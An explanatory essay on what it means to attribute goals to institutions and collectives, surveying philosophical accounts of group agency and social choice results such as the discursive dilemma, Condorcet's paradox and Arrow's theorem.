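# Goals and Alignment in Collectives of Institutions and Individuals

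## What does it mean to say that an institution wants something?

People attribute goals to organisations as readily as to one another. Newspapers report what a government intends or what Google wants. Economists often model a firm as a single decision-maker with its own beliefs and preferences, and scholars of international relations have modelled states the same way, notably in game-theoretic accounts of the Cold War. It is unclear what such statements describe, since every organisation consists of people who have their own wants.

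An engineer works in the design department of a firm that makes washing machines, designing their motors. The firm operates in a state that taxes it and sets its safety rules. The engineer may want a promotion, the department a larger budget, the firm a larger share of the market and the state more jobs. A *collective* is any set of individuals or smaller groups considered as a unit, whether or not it is organised, and those individuals or groups are its *members*. The design department is therefore a collective that has the engineer as a member, and it is itself a member of the firm. Each layer of such an arrangement is a *level*. An *institution* is a lasting organisation or body of rules that structures what its members do. Firms, states and courts are institutions, and so are markets, although they have no board or headquarters.

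Now suppose a journalist writes that this firm wants to make cheaper machines. The sentence has at least four readings.

### Four readings of "the firm wants X"

Saying that a firm wants cheaper machines may mean that most people in it want them, which a staff survey could settle. The philosopher Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), calls this an aggregate attitude, a summary of individuals' attitudes produced by some rule, such as majority vote or averaging. The summary depends on the rule, so if 55 per cent of the staff favour cheaper machines, the staff "want" them under simple majority but not under a two-thirds rule, and there is no further fact about which answer is correct. An aggregate attitude also need not affect what the group does. Pollsters can report what teenagers like although teenagers never act as a body, and a firm whose employees nearly all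 favour cheaper machines may go on raising its prices.

It also matters whose attitudes go into the summary. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, compares two statements about Russia. The first, "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil", is naturally read as being about most Russians. The second is that Russia began the Brest-Litovsk peace talks in 1917 expecting milder German demands than it got. This is about the diplomats at the table, perhaps only the chief negotiators. "The firm" can likewise mean the workforce, the shareholders or a handful of directors. Pettigrew, who writes about beliefs rather than wants, recommends giving up such statements because he finds that they have many ambiguities of this kind, which context resolves poorly. A less drastic remedy is to specify which people or which system one means, and the grounds for the claim. A *goal attribution*,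 in this fuller sense, is the claim that a given system has a given goal, together with the evidence for it.

The journalist might instead mean that the members are working together for cheaper machines, which takes more than a shared wish. An engineer who redesigns the motor to save four euros wastes the effort unless the purchasing department orders the new parts and the factory retools for them, so each has reason to act only if the others will. List captures the awareness this requires with his notion of a common attitude, in which every member holds the attitude, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. He illustrates the difficulty with two generals who can win only by attacking together and who communicate through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. However many confirmations they exchange, the sender of the last one cannot know that it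 arrived. Other philosophers think joint action needs more. John Searle posits a special kind of "we-intention" in each participant's mind, and Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together create a "plural subject" that has the intention. List doubts that either is needed to explain coordination.

Coordination of this sort can also rest on a mistake about what other members want. On some university campuses, students believe that other students are more comfortable with heavy drinking than they are, and the drinking may persist even though many participants dislike it. A department could likewise pursue cheapness for years while each member privately opposes it and is convinced that the rest are in favour.

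A third possibility is that the firm as a unit pursues cheaper machines. This treats the firm as an *agent*, a system whose behaviour can be explained well by beliefs and goals. On List's definition, an agent has beliefs about its environment, goals for that environment, and a capacity to act on the goals in line with the beliefs. For him, a belief is whatever state of the system represents how things are, and a *goal* is whatever state specifies how things are to be and steers action towards it. In the washing-machine firm, sales forecasts and cost accounts might serve as beliefs, and a price target that the board has adopted might serve as a goal, provided that budgets and orders respond to it. A collective that meets the definition is a *group agent*, and its goals need not match those of any member. List gives the example of a state whose intelligence services hold information that guides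 its actions but has never occurred to most citizens. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have worked out in detail how a collective must be organised to be a group agent.

Finally, the firm may merely tend to produce cheaper machines. Purchasing managers earn bonuses for savings, retailers press for discounts, and engineers who delay a launch over an expensive part miss promotions, so the machines get cheaper every year although nobody decided that they should. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) took roughly this view of organisations in general, including universities, hospitals, cities and the US federal government. It described a firm as a legal fiction, an artificial person created by law, which serves as the meeting point for contracts among owners, workers, suppliers, lenders and customers. On this account, what people call the firm's behaviour is "the outcome of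 a complex equilibrium process" in which the conflicting aims of these individuals come into balance. Jensen and Meckling thought it as much an error to attribute intentions to a company as to the wheat market.

(Their paper also uses "agent" in a different sense, which is standard in economics: a person whom somebody else, the principal, engages to act on their behalf, as shareholders engage a manager. Debates about group agency concern the philosophical sense, a system with beliefs and goals.)

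The observation about contracts is hard to dispute, but it does not prove the conclusion by itself. A human being's behaviour is also the outcome of a complex process, among cells that want nothing. List makes the same comparison, saying that a group agent's beliefs and goals belong to the organised whole, much as a person's beliefs belong to the person and not to some set of neurons. The comparison shows that something made of parts can have goals, but it does not settle whether any particular firm is more like a person than like the wheat market.

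The readings are easiest to tell apart when something changes. Suppose the bonus scheme for purchasing managers lapses and costs start to rise slowly. We can't predict what will happen next from the staff survey. If employees are pursuing cheaper machines as a joint effort, they will look for other savings as long as each expects the rest to keep going. If the firm is pursuing them as a unit, someone will report the increase and the firm will correct it by changing suppliers or writing a new scheme, even after the people who first cared about the target have left. If cheapness was a by-product of the bonuses, the machines will get more expensive and nothing in the firm will work to reverse it.

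### A corporation and a crowd

List contrasts corporations and courts with the people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment. Most of those people may want to get out of the rain, so the crowd can have an aggregate attitude. It can also produce an outcome, such as a stampede in which panicked people crush one another. But the stampede is best explained as a by-product of many individual reactions, and List sees no more reason to attribute agency to the crowd than to the snow in an avalanche. The crowd has no procedure for gathering information, settling on an aim or dividing up the work, whereas a corporation has boards, committees and accounts for these purposes.

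Legal status is a poor guide to whether an organisation is an agent. A dormant company with a registration number and no staff is a legal person but has nothing in it that could form a plan, while an unregistered smuggling ring may plan very well. Agents also need not be perfectly rational. People reason badly in many well-studied ways and are still agents, and List allows organisations the same local failings. But he holds that anyone who claims a group is an agent has to show it, whereas everyone presumes that a human being is an agent and gives up the presumption only in the face of severe and persistent disorder.

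### Dennett's three stances

The usual way to take up that burden starts from the work of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett, who asked what justifies attributing beliefs and desires to anything. He distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* reasons from what the thing is made of and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen if a pot is left on the burner too long. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, so almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

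Dennett (1971) introduced the *intentional stance* in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess-playing computer. He pointed out that the best such machines were already too complicated for even their designers to predict by following the program. An opponent can still predict the machine's moves fairly well by treating it as a rational player. The opponent assumes that the machine has certain information (the position on the board) and certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces), works out the most sensible move given both, and expects that move. Because this method assumes that the machine is well designed, it fails when the design is flawed.

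Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that anyone can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He considers the objection that the stance fits even a lectern, which could be said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. He answers that these attributions add no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. Attributing beliefs and desires to people, animals and chess computers makes their behaviour much easier to predict.

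In 1971 Dennett said only that we can explain and predict certain systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and he set aside whether they really have any. By 1981 he made the stronger claim that having beliefs is just being a system whose behavior can be predicted reliably and extensively by taking this stance. We can apply the method to institutions while accepting only the weaker claim.

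The intentional stance suits collectives for three reasons. It does not require a brain or consciousness, a requirement that would exclude firms and states from the start. The other stances are also of limited use for predicting what collectives do. Nobody can predict a company's behaviour from the physics of its employees. Something like the design stance works for routine matters, since a supplier can predict from the company's organisation chart and rulebook that the accounts department will pay within thirty days, but it is little help when the firm meets a situation for which it has no procedure. Finally, the intentional stance relies on patterns that survive changes of detail. In Dennett's example, a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, and countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords, by any number of different people, would have had the same effect on the market.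 A firm whose staff turns over every few years can show a pattern of that kind if its conduct stays consistent.

Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, applied the idea to companies. If petrol prices rise, for example, we can predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles, because it wants to avoid losses on them and believes that fewer people will buy them. Tollefsen's *Interpreting Organizations* defends the stronger conclusion that organisations are genuine agents, because they have a rational point of view from which they deliberate and bear responsibility.

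The Ford example is less decisive than it looks, because Ford's executives presumably want to avoid losses too, and they see the same petrol prices. If Ford's behaviour can be predicted from what its executives want, then attributing a goal to Ford adds as little as attributing one to the lectern. Attributing a goal to Ford is informative when it helps predict something that facts about particular executives do not, such as that the policy will continue after they leave. The intentional stance therefore provides a test of whether a collective has a goal of its own, and many collectives probably fail it.

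### Three questions and their origins

The oldest of the questions is when a collective has goals. Law has treated some organisations as persons for centuries, and Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man in *Leviathan* (1651). Anthony Quinton took the sceptical view in 1975, arguing that when we say the working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that all or most workers are, and anything beyond that is metaphor. Peter French argued in the 1980s that corporations bear moral responsibility much as people do, and List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gave the most systematic defence of the view that groups literally have goals. Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's largely conceptual case with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experimental work on how humans came to act together.

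A second question is how collectives and their members shape one another. A firm selects and trains its engineers, and the engineers change the firm. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have also studied this question since 2022. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, founded at Charles University in Prague, observed in its announcement that year that one can usually model both a company and its employees as agents. The group argued that game theory describes how agents at the same level interact, but that no comparably good theory describes how an agent relates to the agents inside it.

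The third question is whether a whole civilisation must be aligned with its people for its future to go well. *Alignment* here means the degree to which a system, such as an AI or an institution, produces what the people concerned want. A system can be aligned in this sense without having goals. A washing-machine firm may serve its customers well even if it makes cheap machines only because of its bonus scheme. Nor does a clear and stable purpose guarantee that a firm will serve its customers well. The Prague group uses the term "alignment interface" for any point where two systems with different goals meet, such as an AI and its developers or a company and a government. It expects the problems at different interfaces to interact strongly. For example, an AI that faithfully carries out its company's aims will serve the public only as far as the company does.

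## What must a group be like to have goals of its own?

List and Pettit's three conditions (beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them) apply to any agent, human or not. They are this general because, as List (2019) explains in *Group Responsibility*, a definition written specially for groups would leave it unclear what a company has in common with a human being, an animal or a robot. But such general conditions are easy to meet. List accepts that even a thermostat can count as a very simple agent, since it has one state that represents the room's temperature, another that represents the target, and a way of bringing the room to that target.

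Much of the disagreement among philosophers is therefore about how a group must be organised to have beliefs and goals of its own, which is a narrower question than the definition. For example, people write a company's sales forecasts and set its price target, and some philosophers think no form of organisation could make these the company's own beliefs and goals.

### A plan for making plans

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, lists what a human group needs if it is to act as an agent:

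1. Purposive flexibility: the group pursues its goals across varied circumstances and adjusts what it does to each.
2. Acquiescence: members knowingly play their parts and accept that others will play theirs.
3. An authorised voice: members let some source of directions speak for the group.
4. A constructed voice: members build that voice through a procedure, instead of borrowing it from one person or from a simple majority.
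5. A capacity for commitment: the group can bind itself by what it tells others.

Pettit explains flexibility with the example of people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Nobody can reach the child alone, but everyone can see that a human chain would work, so they form one. They act together, yet Pettit denies that they are a group agent, because nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been on a hike and the child had been in danger on a crumbling cliff. A firm, by contrast, has what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans". If the price of steel doubles, the washing-machine firm has people whose job is to notice, and a procedure for deciding whether to switch materials or raise prices. These arrangements determine, at least roughly, what the firm would do, even if its staff change.

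Colonies of ants and bees are also flexible, but through more or less automatic dispositions. Pettit thinks human groups cannot work this way, because people regard whatever they do for a group as their own action, for which others may hold them responsible. Members therefore have to go along with the group knowingly. They need not do so gladly or have an acceptable alternative. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starvation still acquiesces in Pettit's sense. Members also don't have to share the group's goals. An engineer who thinks cheap machines are a mistake but designs the cheaper motor anyway helps the firm pursue a goal that the engineer rejects.

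The idea of an authorised voice comes from Hobbes. In his simplest design, the members of a company of merchants or a commonwealth establish a single spokesperson, who sets the group's aims and assumptions, revises them when necessary and distributes the tasks. The spokesperson's announcement itself establishes the group's view, whereas a press officer reports what a board has already decided. The announcement can have this effect only because the members have agreed to follow it.

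It is doubtful that people create a new agent by agreeing to carry out one person's desires. Pettit points out that one could just as well describe the result as a single powerful individual, the dictator. A defender of Hobbes could reply that offices outlast the people who hold them, so when a new monarch inherits a predecessor's debts and treaties, those commitments belong to something other than either monarch's will.

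Hobbes also allowed the majority to serve as the group's voice. This fails for a different reason. Majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. Under Pettit's remedy, the straw vote, members vote on each issue, check the result against their earlier votes, and discuss which vote to give up if there is a clash. Whichever they choose, the group will end up with at least one view that a majority rejected. Pettit concludes that such a group has to make up its own mind, because no rule for counting votes can do that for it.

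The group gains the ability to make promises. A person who fails to act on a stated intention can plead "I was wrong about what I wanted" or "I changed my mind". On Pettit's account, a group can never plead that it misread its own mind, because its voice creates its attitudes rather than reporting them. It can also give up the excuse of a changed mind by pledging to do something, provided the benefit of being trusted is large enough for it to keep the intention. Pettit thinks any group with the first four elements will have this capacity, and that companies could hardly deal with creditors, customers and workers without it.

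Commitment also matters as evidence that a group is an agent. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (Pettit, 2014) argues that for a human being, interactions with the impersonal environment and with other persons may both be relevant evidence, but that in practice only interactions with other persons, as direct or indirect evidence, can establish that a group is an agent. The washing-machine firm makes this plausible. Its prices could fall every year because it has a goal or, equally, as a by-product of bonuses. But a retailer who negotiates a contract with the firm, complains about a late delivery and receives compensation has seen the firm's information, aims and actions respond to one another. The argument leaves less room for attempts to detect group agents from their behaviour alone, but it concerns only how we can tell, and a group could in principle be an agent without giving anyone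 the chance to find out.

### People who act together

Pettit does not consider a chain of rescuers a group agent, but the rescuers do act together, and several philosophers have tried to explain what acting together requires. Michael Bratman explains it using only the intentions of individuals. When two friends paint a house together, each intends that *they* paint it, and these intentions interlock, so the friends can coordinate their plans and bargain over the details. One friend can intend something that depends on the other's free choice as long as the other's cooperation is predictable. Searle's "we-intentions" also exist only in individual brains, so his account does not require a group mind.

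Gilbert's account of plural subjects requires more. Members must share at least one goal, and each must be aware of it, aware that it is shared, and aware that each of the others is ready to commit to pursuing it as a body. Cripps (2011), in *Collectivities without Intention*, objects that these conditions exclude members of the most familiar groups. A baby belongs to its family without being aware of any shared goal, and so does a teenage rebel who lives at home and eats the food but denies having any part in family life. Gilbert answers that the core members can adopt entry rules, or treat others as members for practical purposes. Cripps replies that this would allow two young cousins who start a fan club to enrol all their relatives without asking them.

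The objection works against Gilbert's conditions as an account of who belongs to a group. It is weaker against them as an account of what makes a group act, since a family's adults can jointly commit to moving house whether or not the baby counts as a member. Cripps instead proposes that people form a collectivity when they depend on one another to achieve some goal or satisfy some basic interest, even if they do not realise it. This covers the baby and the rebel, but also all divorced fathers unhappy with the law on access to their children, because changing the law for one would change it for all. These fathers have a reason to organise, but until they do, they have no way to settle on a plan as a group, so mutual dependence is not enough for group agency.

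Joint intention has another use in Pettit's theory, where it explains how a group agent gets started. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, sets out the four conditions that List and Pettit give for it:

1. Each person intends that they together promote some purpose.
2. Each intends to play a part in doing so.
3. Each has these intentions because of a belief that the others have similar ones.
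4. All of this is a matter of common awareness.

The conditions matter because a group that reforms its own decision-making seems to be acting as an agent before it has become one. Townsend gives the example of a television station that surveys viewers about showing Olympic diving. A majority wants the diving to replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*, but one majority opposes dropping the first and another opposes dropping the second. The viewers simply disagree, which doesn't make them irrational. The pattern would become a problem for them only if they pooled their money and bought the station. A group therefore seems to need a purpose of its own before inconsistency is a problem for it.

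Townsend grants that joint intention explains the pressure to be consistent, since individuals who share a purpose each have an interest in preventing contradictory decisions. But he argues that Pettit has no coherent account of how the collective responds to that pressure, and suggests that whether a group is a person depends partly on whether other people recognise it as one. I think Pettit's best defence is the beach example.

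People can form a chain before they become a group agent, just as the founders of a company can jointly draw up its rules before the company exists.

### Rationality, acceptance or self-maintenance

Carol Rovane bases agency on a commitment to being rational, which requires an agent to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what those beliefs imply and rank its preferences consistently. Rovane holds that there is one agent wherever there is a commitment to meet these standards from a single point of view. That agent may be a whole human being, a group, or even one of several agents within a single human life. To find out whether a committee is an agent, one would look for a voting procedure or an authorised expert that keeps the committee's decisions consistent.

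Raimo Tuomela holds that a group agent exists because people accept that it does. Its members collectively accept an ethos, the group's central aims and practices, and act for reasons based on it. On this view, John and Jane already form a group agent if they jointly intend to paint their house, and they form three if they also run a book club and play in a band. Members hold positions that others can take over, so the group may outlive its founders. Tuomela regards group agents as partly fictitious because they have no brain and cannot literally reason. But they have real effects, because people behave differently when they act as members.

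Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, objects that both accounts rely too heavily on human psychology. Rovane's conditions mention beliefs and commitments. Groups may have these only metaphorically, and plants and bacteria pursue their own survival without either. Tuomela's conditions require members to know and agree on more than they usually do in a large organisation. A worker may carry out one small step without knowing its purpose, and software or machines may carry out the next. Tuomela's defenders could answer that only the group's decision-makers need to accept its ethos, though Lewis-Martin doubts that even executives always do.

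In place of these conditions Lewis-Martin proposes that a group agent is a self-sustaining system that acts on its environment in pursuit of some goal. It is self-sustaining if it satisfies two requirements taken from a theory of living things:

1. Operational closure: the processes that make up the system produce and maintain one another, as a plant's roots, stem and leaves do.
2. Precariousness: each of these processes would stop or run down without the support of the others.

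A university qualifies because teaching, research, administration and enrolment keep one another going. A crystal does not qualify because it is not precarious. Once a chemical process has formed it, it persists without further activity. John and Jane do not qualify either, since Jane can go on painting if John is injured. They might qualify if they started a painting business in which John found the customers and Jane did the work, because each job would then depend on the other. Even the rescuers on the beach qualify, because their chain collapses if someone in the middle lets go. Lewis-Martin sees no reason why an agent should have to last longer than one rescue.

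This account allows an organisation to have automated parts, but it draws the organisation's boundaries less clearly than Lewis-Martin suggests. Lewis-Martin places customers outside a business, just as the sun is outside a plant, but seems to count students among the people who make up a university. Yet customers and students both keep an organisation going and depend on what it does. The verdict on the rescuers is also open to Pettit's objection. The rescuers' dependence on one another explains why their chain holds together, but it does not show that the group would pursue the rescue by other means if the chain failed.

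### The case against group agents

Ludwig (2016), in *From Individual to Plural Agency*, argues that everyday talk of groups doing things does not commit us to group agents. If two people carry a piano upstairs, there is one event with two agents, and the pair is not a third. Similarly, a group shares an intention when each member intends that they bring something about together, according to a shared plan. In later work Ludwig extends this analysis to institutions, whose members act in socially recognised roles. When a court convicts someone, the agents are the people whose roles enable them to contribute to the conviction.

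On Ludwig's analysis, only the members of a group are agents, but he still accepts that groups do things, intentionally and unintentionally. He even accepts that any random set of people who each do something have done something as a group. These are claims about the meaning of sentences that describe group action. Johannes Himmelreich offered the problem of inconsistent majorities as a counterexample. For example, a court may reach a verdict that most of its judges reject. In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, Ludwig replies that the objection works only against a simplified version of the analysis.

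List, however, bases his defence of group agents on scientific explanation, not grammar. He argues that social scientists cannot explain what some collectives do without the idea of agency, and that if science cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that the thing has that property. We accept physical forces on similar grounds. List also extends his comparison with a person's neurons from attitudes to actions. If a device that was itself an agent took over the work of part of a person's brain, the person would still be the one who acts. So even if Ludwig is right about the sentences, group agents may still exist.

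A more direct challenge is that explanations in terms of members are better. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) argues that group agency can be a useful fiction but that the real agents are individuals. His argument depends on how members interact, since a procedure that keeps a group's judgments consistent may give members a reason to misrepresent their own. Suppose a board will close a factory if it votes both that demand is falling and that repairs are too expensive. A director who wants to save the factory may vote that repairs are affordable without believing it. An observer would then misunderstand the board's judgment about repairs by treating it as the board's belief, but could explain it by knowing what the directors want.

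This is a serious objection to treating every official judgment as a belief. It is weaker against groups whose conduct stays the same while their members and factions change, because an explanation based on the current directors would have to be replaced whenever the directors changed. Individuals also distort their own judgments to reach conclusions they like, and we do not usually infer that those people are fictional agents. The strength of the fictionalist argument therefore depends on how common strategic voting is in a given organisation and how much of the organisation's behaviour it explains.

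*Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own* (Roth, 2014) examines the argument from inconsistent votes to group minds. Roth imagines three colleagues who must get from Chicago's airport to a conference. Majorities judge the train safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough, so the group decides to take it, although each colleague thinks they should not, for a different reason. Pettit takes such gaps between the members' views and the group's decision as a sign that the group has a mind of its own.

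Roth replies that someone has to bridge the gap. If social scientists need group minds for their explanations, the argument is only as strong as their theories, which have individualist rivals, whereas well-established physics has no comparable rivals. If the need for consistency is instead practical, somebody must feel it. It cannot be the group, because Pettit is still trying to prove that the group exists as a thinking subject. It must be the members, so each of them has a reason of their own to uphold the group's decisions. But then their intentions explain much of why they board the train, and the gap that was supposed to reveal a group mind is smaller.

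Pettit has a reasonable reply, at least to the last step. An intention to respect whatever the group decides does not specify what the group will decide. To predict that the three colleagues will end up on the train, we have to know what they settled on together, and their personal opinions about the train would not reveal that. Their loyalty explains why they act on the group's decision, but what they do depends on the decision itself. This supports the claim that a group can have an intention that none of its members had beforehand, but not the claim that the group has anything like a human mind.

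Roth raises a further problem about how groups carry out their intentions. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday has settled the matter. If the question is still open on Saturday, though nothing has changed, the person never really intended to go. Suppose a group of graduate students decides to complain to the head of department and leaves it to Andre to do so. If Andre is free to decide whether to act for the group, the group seems to have settled nothing. Predicting that somebody will probably speak up is not enough, because an agent whose attempt fails tries again, whereas someone whose prediction fails merely revises it. Roth's solution is that a member can act directly on the group's intention, without first deciding whether to adopt it. Organisations also have more ordinary safeguards, such as deadlines, deputies and follow-up meetings, which make it likely that someone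 else will act if Andre forgets. These do not solve the philosophical puzzle, but they do distinguish groups that carry out their decisions from groups that only make them.

### Five collectives compared

Few of these philosophers discuss a jazz band, and several entries below apply their conditions to cases the philosophers did not consider. The band is a quartet that plays together every week, the crowd is the one caught in the rain in Times Square, and the market is the wheat market.

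| Account and main condition | Firm | Jazz band | Crowd | Market | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit: organised beliefs and goals | Yes | Only if it can settle plans beyond the next performance | No | No | Yes |
| Pettit (2014): engagement with other persons | Yes | If it makes agreements as a band | No | No | Yes |
| Hobbes: an authorised voice | Yes | If the players authorise one | No | No | Yes |
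| Gilbert: joint commitment | Only if members are jointly committed | Yes | No | No | Yes, with infants as members by stipulation |
| Rovane: commitment to rational unity | Yes | If the players reason as one | No | No | Yes |
| Tuomela: a collectively accepted ethos | Yes, if members accept it | Yes | No | No | Yes, if members accept it |
| Lewis-Martin: a self-sustaining system with a goal | Yes | Probably, if the players depend on one another | No | No, but see below | Probably |
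| Ludwig: only members are agents | No | No | No | No | No |

The jazz band divides the accounts most clearly. Its players share an aim, listen closely and adapt to one another within seconds, which is enough for Gilbert or Tuomela. For List and Pettit, the band's status depends on what would happen if the club closed or the drummer left. The band is a small group agent if the players have some way of deciding whether to find another venue, but a joint activity if they would just stop playing together. The firm, by contrast, easily passes List and Pettit's test even if most employees are indifferent to its aims, but that indifference is a problem for accounts that depend on shared commitment or acceptance.

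The market is a harder case for Lewis-Martin than the table suggests. Buyers and sellers attract each other, and trade declines if either group stays away, so a market seems to meet both requirements for a self-sustaining system. Lewis-Martin nevertheless treats talk of what the market demands as metaphor. The condition about goals must be what excludes the market, since the market as a whole does not act to restore any particular price or volume of wheat. Prices do return to balance after a disturbance, but traders pursuing their own ends can explain that without the market having a goal.

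### Holding groups responsible

The answer affects whom we can blame. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found very poor safety standards at every level of the operating company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List warns against concluding from this alone that the company was to blame, because some harms, like the injuries in a freak stampede, may be nobody's fault. On his account, a group can bear responsibility only if it is an agent that can make moral judgments about its choices and be guided by them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls what it does. A company with a working safety committee and the power to cancel a sailing could meet all these conditions. List suggests that the law should require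 powerful organisations to show that they meet these conditions before granting them a licence, so that a company unfit to be held responsible could not run ferries.

Blaming the company does not excuse its managers, directors or founders, who may be responsible for what they knowingly did, approved or designed. But their individual shares of the blame may not add up to all the blame for what the company did. If a board votes nine to one for a dangerous cost-cutting measure, no single director could have changed the result by voting differently. Lewis-Martin argues that when a loose set of individuals does wrong, the response should target those individuals, whereas a group agent may need a new structure or different incentives. People who deny that groups can be agents can still favour fining companies to change what their members have reason to do, but they cannot think the company itself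 deserves the fine.

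## Can a group's goals be computed from its members' goals?

Even if we knew exactly what every director of the washing-machine firm believes and wants, we may not be able to work out the firm's own goals by counting votes or taking an average. Combining members' judgments or preferences into a single collective one is called *aggregation*, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to do it. Its most famous results show that some of the most natural methods can produce contradictions even when every member is consistent.

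### Three judges and a contract

A court of three judges has to decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Let p be the claim that the contract forbade a certain action, and q the claim that the defendant took that action. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if both claims are true. The judges disagree:

| | p | q | p and q (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
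| Second judge | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Third judge | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority of the court | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority judgments contradict each other. If the court adopted all of them, it would hold that the contract forbade the action, that the defendant took it, and that the defendant is not liable. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described such a case in 1986. Philosophers call the general problem, which can arise whenever a group votes on connected questions, the *discursive dilemma*. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, in which case the defendant wins two to one, or by voting only on p and q and deducing the verdict from the results, in which case the defendant loses. The verdict therefore depends on the procedure, even though the judges' opinions stay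 the same.

These are judgments about facts, but the same problem affects goals. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, points out that accepting a proposition could also mean wanting it to be true. A board might have a majority for a cheaper machine, a majority for a quieter one, and a majority against a machine that is both. Engineers could not carry out all three decisions.

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would help. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule of a similar kind can. They consider a group that has to judge at least p, q, "p and q", and the denial of "p and q". The group's judgments should be complete (for each claim, it accepts either the claim or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). List and Pettit place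 three conditions on the rule that produces these judgments:

1. Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that rational members could hold.
2. Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
3. Systematicity: the group's judgment on each claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

Their theorem is that no rule satisfies all three conditions and always gives complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

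The case of three judges shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court must treat claims with the same number of supporters alike. In the table, p, q and the denial of "p and q" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has rejected the denial. But "p and q" implies p, which it has rejected. This argument does not depend on majority voting, so changing the threshold to two thirds or unanimity does not help.

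Groups reach consistent decisions, so they must give up at least one of these requirements. A court that votes on p and q and derives the verdict gives up systematicity, because it treats some claims as premises and others as conclusions. This works well if the members agree on which claims are the premises, but often they do not. It can also produce decisions that nobody supports, like the decision of Roth's three colleagues to take a train that each of them opposed taking.

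A group can instead give up anonymity and defer to one person or a small subgroup. Many companies do something like this by giving their directors the authority to keep the company's position consistent whatever the shareholders think, though the shareholders can revolt. Deferring to a subgroup solves the problem only if the subgroup can stay consistent itself, since three directors who vote claim by claim can reach inconsistent judgments, just as the judges did. A later theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees, which List reviews, shows that if a group drops anonymity but keeps all the other requirements, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the judgments of one fixed person. A subgroup therefore has to depart from systematicity as well, for example by having the power to step in only when the members' votes conflict.

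Requiring unanimity for every judgment prevents contradictions but gives up completeness, and the group will often be unable to act. Finally, a group's members may be similar enough that the problem never comes up. If an odd number of members can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, majority voting gives consistent results, which match the judgments of the person in the middle. The theorem shows that no rule of this kind works for every possible group, but it doesn't show that contradictions are common, and a board of like-minded directors might vote on every issue for years without producing one.

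### Three directors and a cycle

Preferences cause a similar problem. Suppose that the firm can develop only one new model, which could be cheap, durable or quiet, and that its three directors rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Cheap | Durable | Quiet |
| Ben | Durable | Quiet | Cheap |
| Cleo | Quiet | Cheap | Durable |

Ada and Cleo prefer the cheap model to the durable one, Ada and Ben prefer the durable model to the quiet one, and Ben and Cleo prefer the quiet model to the cheap one. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever model the board picks, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox of voting in 1785.

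A board with such preferences can still reach a decision by voting on two models and then putting the winner against the third, but the model left out of the first vote always wins. If the board first votes between the cheap and durable models, for example, it ends up with the quiet one. A chair who knows the directors' rankings can therefore get any of the three models by choosing the order of the votes.

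The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of combining rankings avoids such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their standard form:

1. Unrestricted domain: the method handles every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
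3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no method meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. Voting on pairs of options meets every condition except social ordering.

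Some political theorists, following William Riker, go too far in concluding that there is no such thing as the will of the people. The first condition requires the method to cope with every logically possible set of preferences, but real preferences are often more orderly. Voters choosing a tax rate, for example, may each have a favourite rate and like other rates less the further they are from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles and that the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Cycles become probable in large electorates if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

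Most familiar elections violate the independence condition instead, which causes its own problems. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, 34 per cent of voters rank x above y above z, 33 per cent rank y above z above x, and 33 per cent rank z above y above x. If each person votes only for their first choice, x wins, although 66 per cent of voters rank it last.

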